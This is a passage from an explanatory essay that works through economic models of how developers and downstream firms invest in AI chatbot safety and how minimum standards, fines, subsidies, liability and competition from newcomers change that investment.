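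The developer profits from its data because they spare the firms an expense, and some of that saving comes back to it through the fee. If two firms pay by the token, the developer recovers a share

*s* = *φ*(1 − *γ*²/4)

of what it saves them. As long as the firms are still adding data of their own, it stops at

*n* = (*msρλ*/*λ*ₚ)^(1/(1−*ρ*)).

### A market with two firms

With the values in the table, *k*ₘ is the square root of 10,000, or 100. At 100 data points, one more saves a firm 10,000/100², or $1, which is what it costs. The developer recovers about 47 cents of every dollar it saves the firms, so it uses about 2,197 data points. These help each firm as much as about 47 of its own would, so each firm adds about 53 more to reach 100.

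A quarter of what a firm gains from cutting its accident costs comes out of its rival's profit. If the two firms could agree on their spending, they would ignore that quarter, so they would choose a total of about 87 (the square root of 7,500) instead of 100. Competition therefore pushes each firm to spend more on safety than is best for the industry.

Customers benefit from this because lower costs lead to lower prices. If the firms also counted their customers' gains, they would aim for about 115. Competition can push safety spending too high even by that measure, but this requires more rivals with similar products. With three firms, it happens only when *γ* is above about 0.78.

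The developer does too little because it pays for all of its data but recovers less than half of the savings. It would be cheapest for the developer to do all the work of reaching 100, which would take 10,000 data points and cost $100. Instead, the developer spends $22 and the firms spend $106. The firms would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has invested.

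The type of fee also matters, because a fee per token raises a firm's cost on every sale and a flat subscription does not. With a subscription, the developer recovers 50 cents of each dollar it saves the firms and contributes 50 instead of 47.

More firms make the developer's work more valuable, because the same data help all of them. With four firms in a market of the same size, each earns less and aims for a total of only about 87, but the developer supplies nearly all of it. With five firms, the developer supplies more than the firms would have aimed for, and the total rises to about 90.

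### Minimums, fines and subsidies

A government could try to raise safety in this market in several ways. The figures below apply Tsoy's formulas to the same example.

| Policy | Developer's contribution | Each firm adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| The developer must use at least 4,900 data points | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Every firm's chatbot must reach 120 | 47 | 73 | 120 |
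| Fines that raise the cost of accidents by 44% | 47 | 73 | 120 |
| A 31% subsidy for the firms' data | 33 | 87 | 120 |
| A 73% subsidy for the developer's data | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The minimum for the developer leaves the total at 100 but cuts the combined bill for safety data from $128 to $109. The firms save $46 on data and pay about $22 more in fees, while the developer's profit falls by about $5. To raise the total, the government would have to require more than 10,000 data points. A minimum of 14,400 would raise the total to 120, but the developer's profit would be about $57 lower than without a rule. Tsoy warns that an overly strict rule could drive the developer out of the market.

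The minimum of 120 for the firms raises safety at their expense. Each spends $20 more on data but gains only $12.50 from fewer accidents, because its rival's costs have fallen too. Customers gain slightly more from lower prices than the firms lose. A minimum of 90 would change nothing, because the firms already exceed it.

Fines can achieve the same total without the government choosing a standard or inspecting chatbots, though it must still find out about accidents. Fines cost the firms more than a minimum does. Each firm's losses from accidents, including the fines, come to $120, compared with $83 under the minimum.

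Subsidies spare the companies expense but need public money. Subsidising the firms would cost the government about $53 and lead the developer to do less, because its data would then save the firms less money. A subsidy for the developer has no effect on the total until it covers more than 53% of the developer's costs, and reaching 120 this way would cost the government about $105. However, the training would cost only $144, compared with $185 when the government subsidises the firms. Tsoy suggests recovering part of a developer subsidy through taxes on the companies that benefit.

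Making the developer liable for accidents improves safety only in some cases. If a law only shifts existing costs from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees and safety stays the same. Adding new liability increases safety if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in safety.

### What repeal would do

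Tsoy does not study repeal, but the formulas imply that if the government repealed the minimum of 120 for the firms, they would aim for 100 again, and each would cut its own data from 73 to 53. If it repealed the minimum for the developer, the split would return to 47 and 53, and the total would remain at 100. Repeal would therefore remove only the safety that the law had added to what the market supplied.

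Safety would probably not fall immediately. A chatbot the firm has already trained stays as safe as it was, and the firm still has its data. Safety would fall when the firm moved to a new model and had to pay for training again, or when it needed examples of new kinds of accident.

Some of the gain could also be permanent if safety data became cheaper while the rule was in force, as airbags did. If data were 31% cheaper, the firms would choose a total of 120 without any rule.

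### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer and colleagues study one developer and one company that adapts the developer's model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The government first announces any minimum standards. The developer then invests in the model's performance and safety, the second company improves it further, and the two share the revenue in fixed proportions.

The arithmetic is easiest in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's 2025 draft of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which includes a version of the game with safety alone. Suppose that the developer brings the model to safety level *x*, and the application company raises it to *y*. Customers pay *y* for the product, which the companies split equally. The developer's work costs *x*² and the application company's costs (*y* − *x*)², so their profits are:

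- developer: *y*/2 − *x*²
- application company: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

Without a rule, the application company earns the most by adding 0.25 to the product's safety level, whatever level it starts from. Any extra work by the developer therefore makes the final product safer and more valuable. The developer also adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the application company to reach 0.49, a lower level of safety than the product already has. The developer can now contribute nothing to safety, because the application company must reach 0.49 by itself to sell anything. The developer saves its own costs and still collects half the revenue, and the final product is less safe than it was without the law.

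| Minimum standard | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the application company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the application company | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the application company | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their checks because they know somebody else will catch the problem.

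With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires and could lower safety by as much as a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate their revenue shares after hearing about the rule, it could still backfire, but only within a narrow range and with modest losses. They proved that backfiring can occur in a broad class of such games, but they do not claim to have measured it under any existing law.

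A strict rule for the application company alone, with a minimum of 1, doubles safety rather than backfiring. But the application company earns nothing, because the developer does just enough work to keep it from giving up. The developer earns more under this rule than under any other in the table. A developer that lobbies for rules on uses rather than models may therefore be trying to pass costs to its customers, even if it also has better arguments.

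Minimums for both companies produce the same safety and raise both profits above their levels without a law. The companies could not reach this result by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had brought the model's safety to 0.5, the application company would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise, but 0.313 by breaking it and adding only 0.25 of safety. The developer would foresee this and do less itself, unless a law made the promise believable.

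This is another reason companies might sincerely ask for regulation, besides wanting to bind their competitors. They would also have reason to defend the law once it was in place, because if the government repealed both minimums, safety would fall back to 0.5 and both companies would lose money. They might be able to replace the law with a contract if a court could verify how much safety work each had done.

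### Why the two papers disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and not directly modelling bargaining or competition between application firms. The most important of these differences seems to be how the developer gets paid.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a fixed share of the revenue, so it loses nothing by leaving more of the safety work to its customer unless the final product becomes less safe. In Tsoy's model, firms negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work, so a firm that expects to spend more on its own safety work will pay less for the AI model.

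Changing only this part of the smaller game stops a weak rule from backfiring. Suppose the two companies negotiated a flat fee after the developer had invested. If the product already met the minimum, the rule would not change how much profit they had to divide. Investing less would only shrink that profit and the developer's fee, so the developer would have no more reason to cut back than it had before the rule.

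The papers also differ on what application companies do without a law. In Tsoy's model, they always add enough data to reach a target, so the total doesn't fall when the developer does less, as long as they are still adding data. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the application company adds a fixed amount. A minimum standard gives it a target instead, so the developer knows that the company will make up for whatever the developer leaves undone.

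Real markets have features of both models. Developers usually set prices after they have trained a model, and large customers negotiate, as Tsoy assumes. But a fee can reflect only the safety work that customers can observe. If a software company can't tell how well a developer has trained its model to resist hidden instructions in an email, it can't demand a discount for poor training. The developer can then save money and leave its customer to deal with the problem, as in Laufer and colleagues' game. Backfiring is therefore most plausible for protections that help buyers but are hard for them to check.

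The EU's AI Act has duties for both layers, so it is not simply the kind of rule that Laufer and colleagues warn about. Its effect would depend on how strict each company's duties are and which protections they cover.

### Harm that companies do not pay for

When no firm pays for a harm to a stranger, *b* is zero in Tsoy's model, so the firms' target for preventing that harm is also zero. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, where bankruptcy caps a company's losses. The result that competition encourages safety therefore applies to harms such as wrong answers about cancelled bookings, but not to biological weapons.

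The risk that a safety rule will backfire has a similar limit. Laufer and colleagues point out in a 2025 conference paper that a minimum standard cannot reduce safety if companies would have invested nothing in it without the rule. If customers don't care about a harm and the developer would have done nothing to prevent it, a weak rule may achieve little, but it can't make the developer do less. Backfiring is a greater concern for safety features that already help sell the product.

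Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts customers' gains from lower prices but leaves out the harm that accidents do to them, which an appendix adds. If customers in the example suffered uncompensated harm equal to the firms' own accident costs, and training could prevent it, the best total would be 150 rather than 115, and the market's total of 100 would fall short by 50 rather than 15. Counting harm to customers can also lower the best total, because safety investment makes products cheaper and so increases sales, which leads to more accidents of any kind that training cannot prevent.

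Both papers assume that companies obey the rules. In Tsoy's example, a firm that secretly stayed at 100 under a minimum of 120 would save $20 on data and lose about $17 through extra accidents, for a net gain of $3.33. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten, a fine of more than $33 would deter it. Under a minimum of 200, the firm would gain $50 by cheating, and the fine would have to exceed $500. A strict standard therefore needs much stronger enforcement than a moderate one, especially for something as hard to inspect as a model's training.

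In Tsoy's extension of the economic model, no developer collects fees from firms that use an open-weight model, so none has a financial reason to add safety data. Each firm in the example would still reach 100, but it would have to supply 99 of that itself. Together, the two firms would spend $198 on safety, compared with the $128 that they and the developer spend on the rented model.

### Safety demands and new competitors

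Safety rules can also affect which companies are in the market. In *Safety versus performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025) examine whether a new developer can compete with an established one that has far more data. They assume the established company must meet stricter safety demands because it has more users and attracts more attention from journalists and regulators.

In the model, each company labels some of its training data with the answers that are best for performance and the rest with the safest answers. When performance and safety conflict, a larger share of safe answers makes the product less useful. The newcomer can enter the market once its product performs at least as well as the established company's.

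More data cannot remove the established company's handicap, because it only helps the company learn the same compromise more precisely. A newcomer can therefore catch up with a finite amount of data even if its rival has an infinite amount. Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider a rival with limited data, using a published estimate of how fast language models improve with more data. When the rival has little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount. In a middle range, the newcomer's requirement grows in proportion to the rival's data to the power of 0.75, so if the rival's data increase 16-fold, the requirement increases only 8-fold. Beyond that range, the newcomer's requirement hardly grows.

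The newcomer's advantage depends on the gap between how much performance each company gives up for safety, so it shrinks if the newcomer has to meet similar safety demands. Each time that gap halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, and about 15 times as much when the gap is smaller.

Governments therefore face a conflict between competition and safety. California's SB 53 helps small developers compete by giving them lighter duties, but some may succeed because their models are less safe. Equal rules would remove that advantage but also protect established companies. Better training methods would protect those companies too if they reduced the conflict between safety and performance.

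Jagadeesan and colleagues' model probably exaggerates the newcomer's advantage. It uses linear regression, a much simpler method than the one behind a chatbot, and it assumes that customers care only about performance. A bank might refuse to buy from an unknown developer because nobody has examined its safety. A newcomer also attracts more scrutiny as it grows, so it may have to add safeguards it initially lacked.

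Even a smaller advantage would matter for a law that covers only large developers, because customers who dislike a required safeguard can move to a company the law doesn't cover. The law would then protect fewer people each year, even if it stayed in force and every large developer kept the safeguard.
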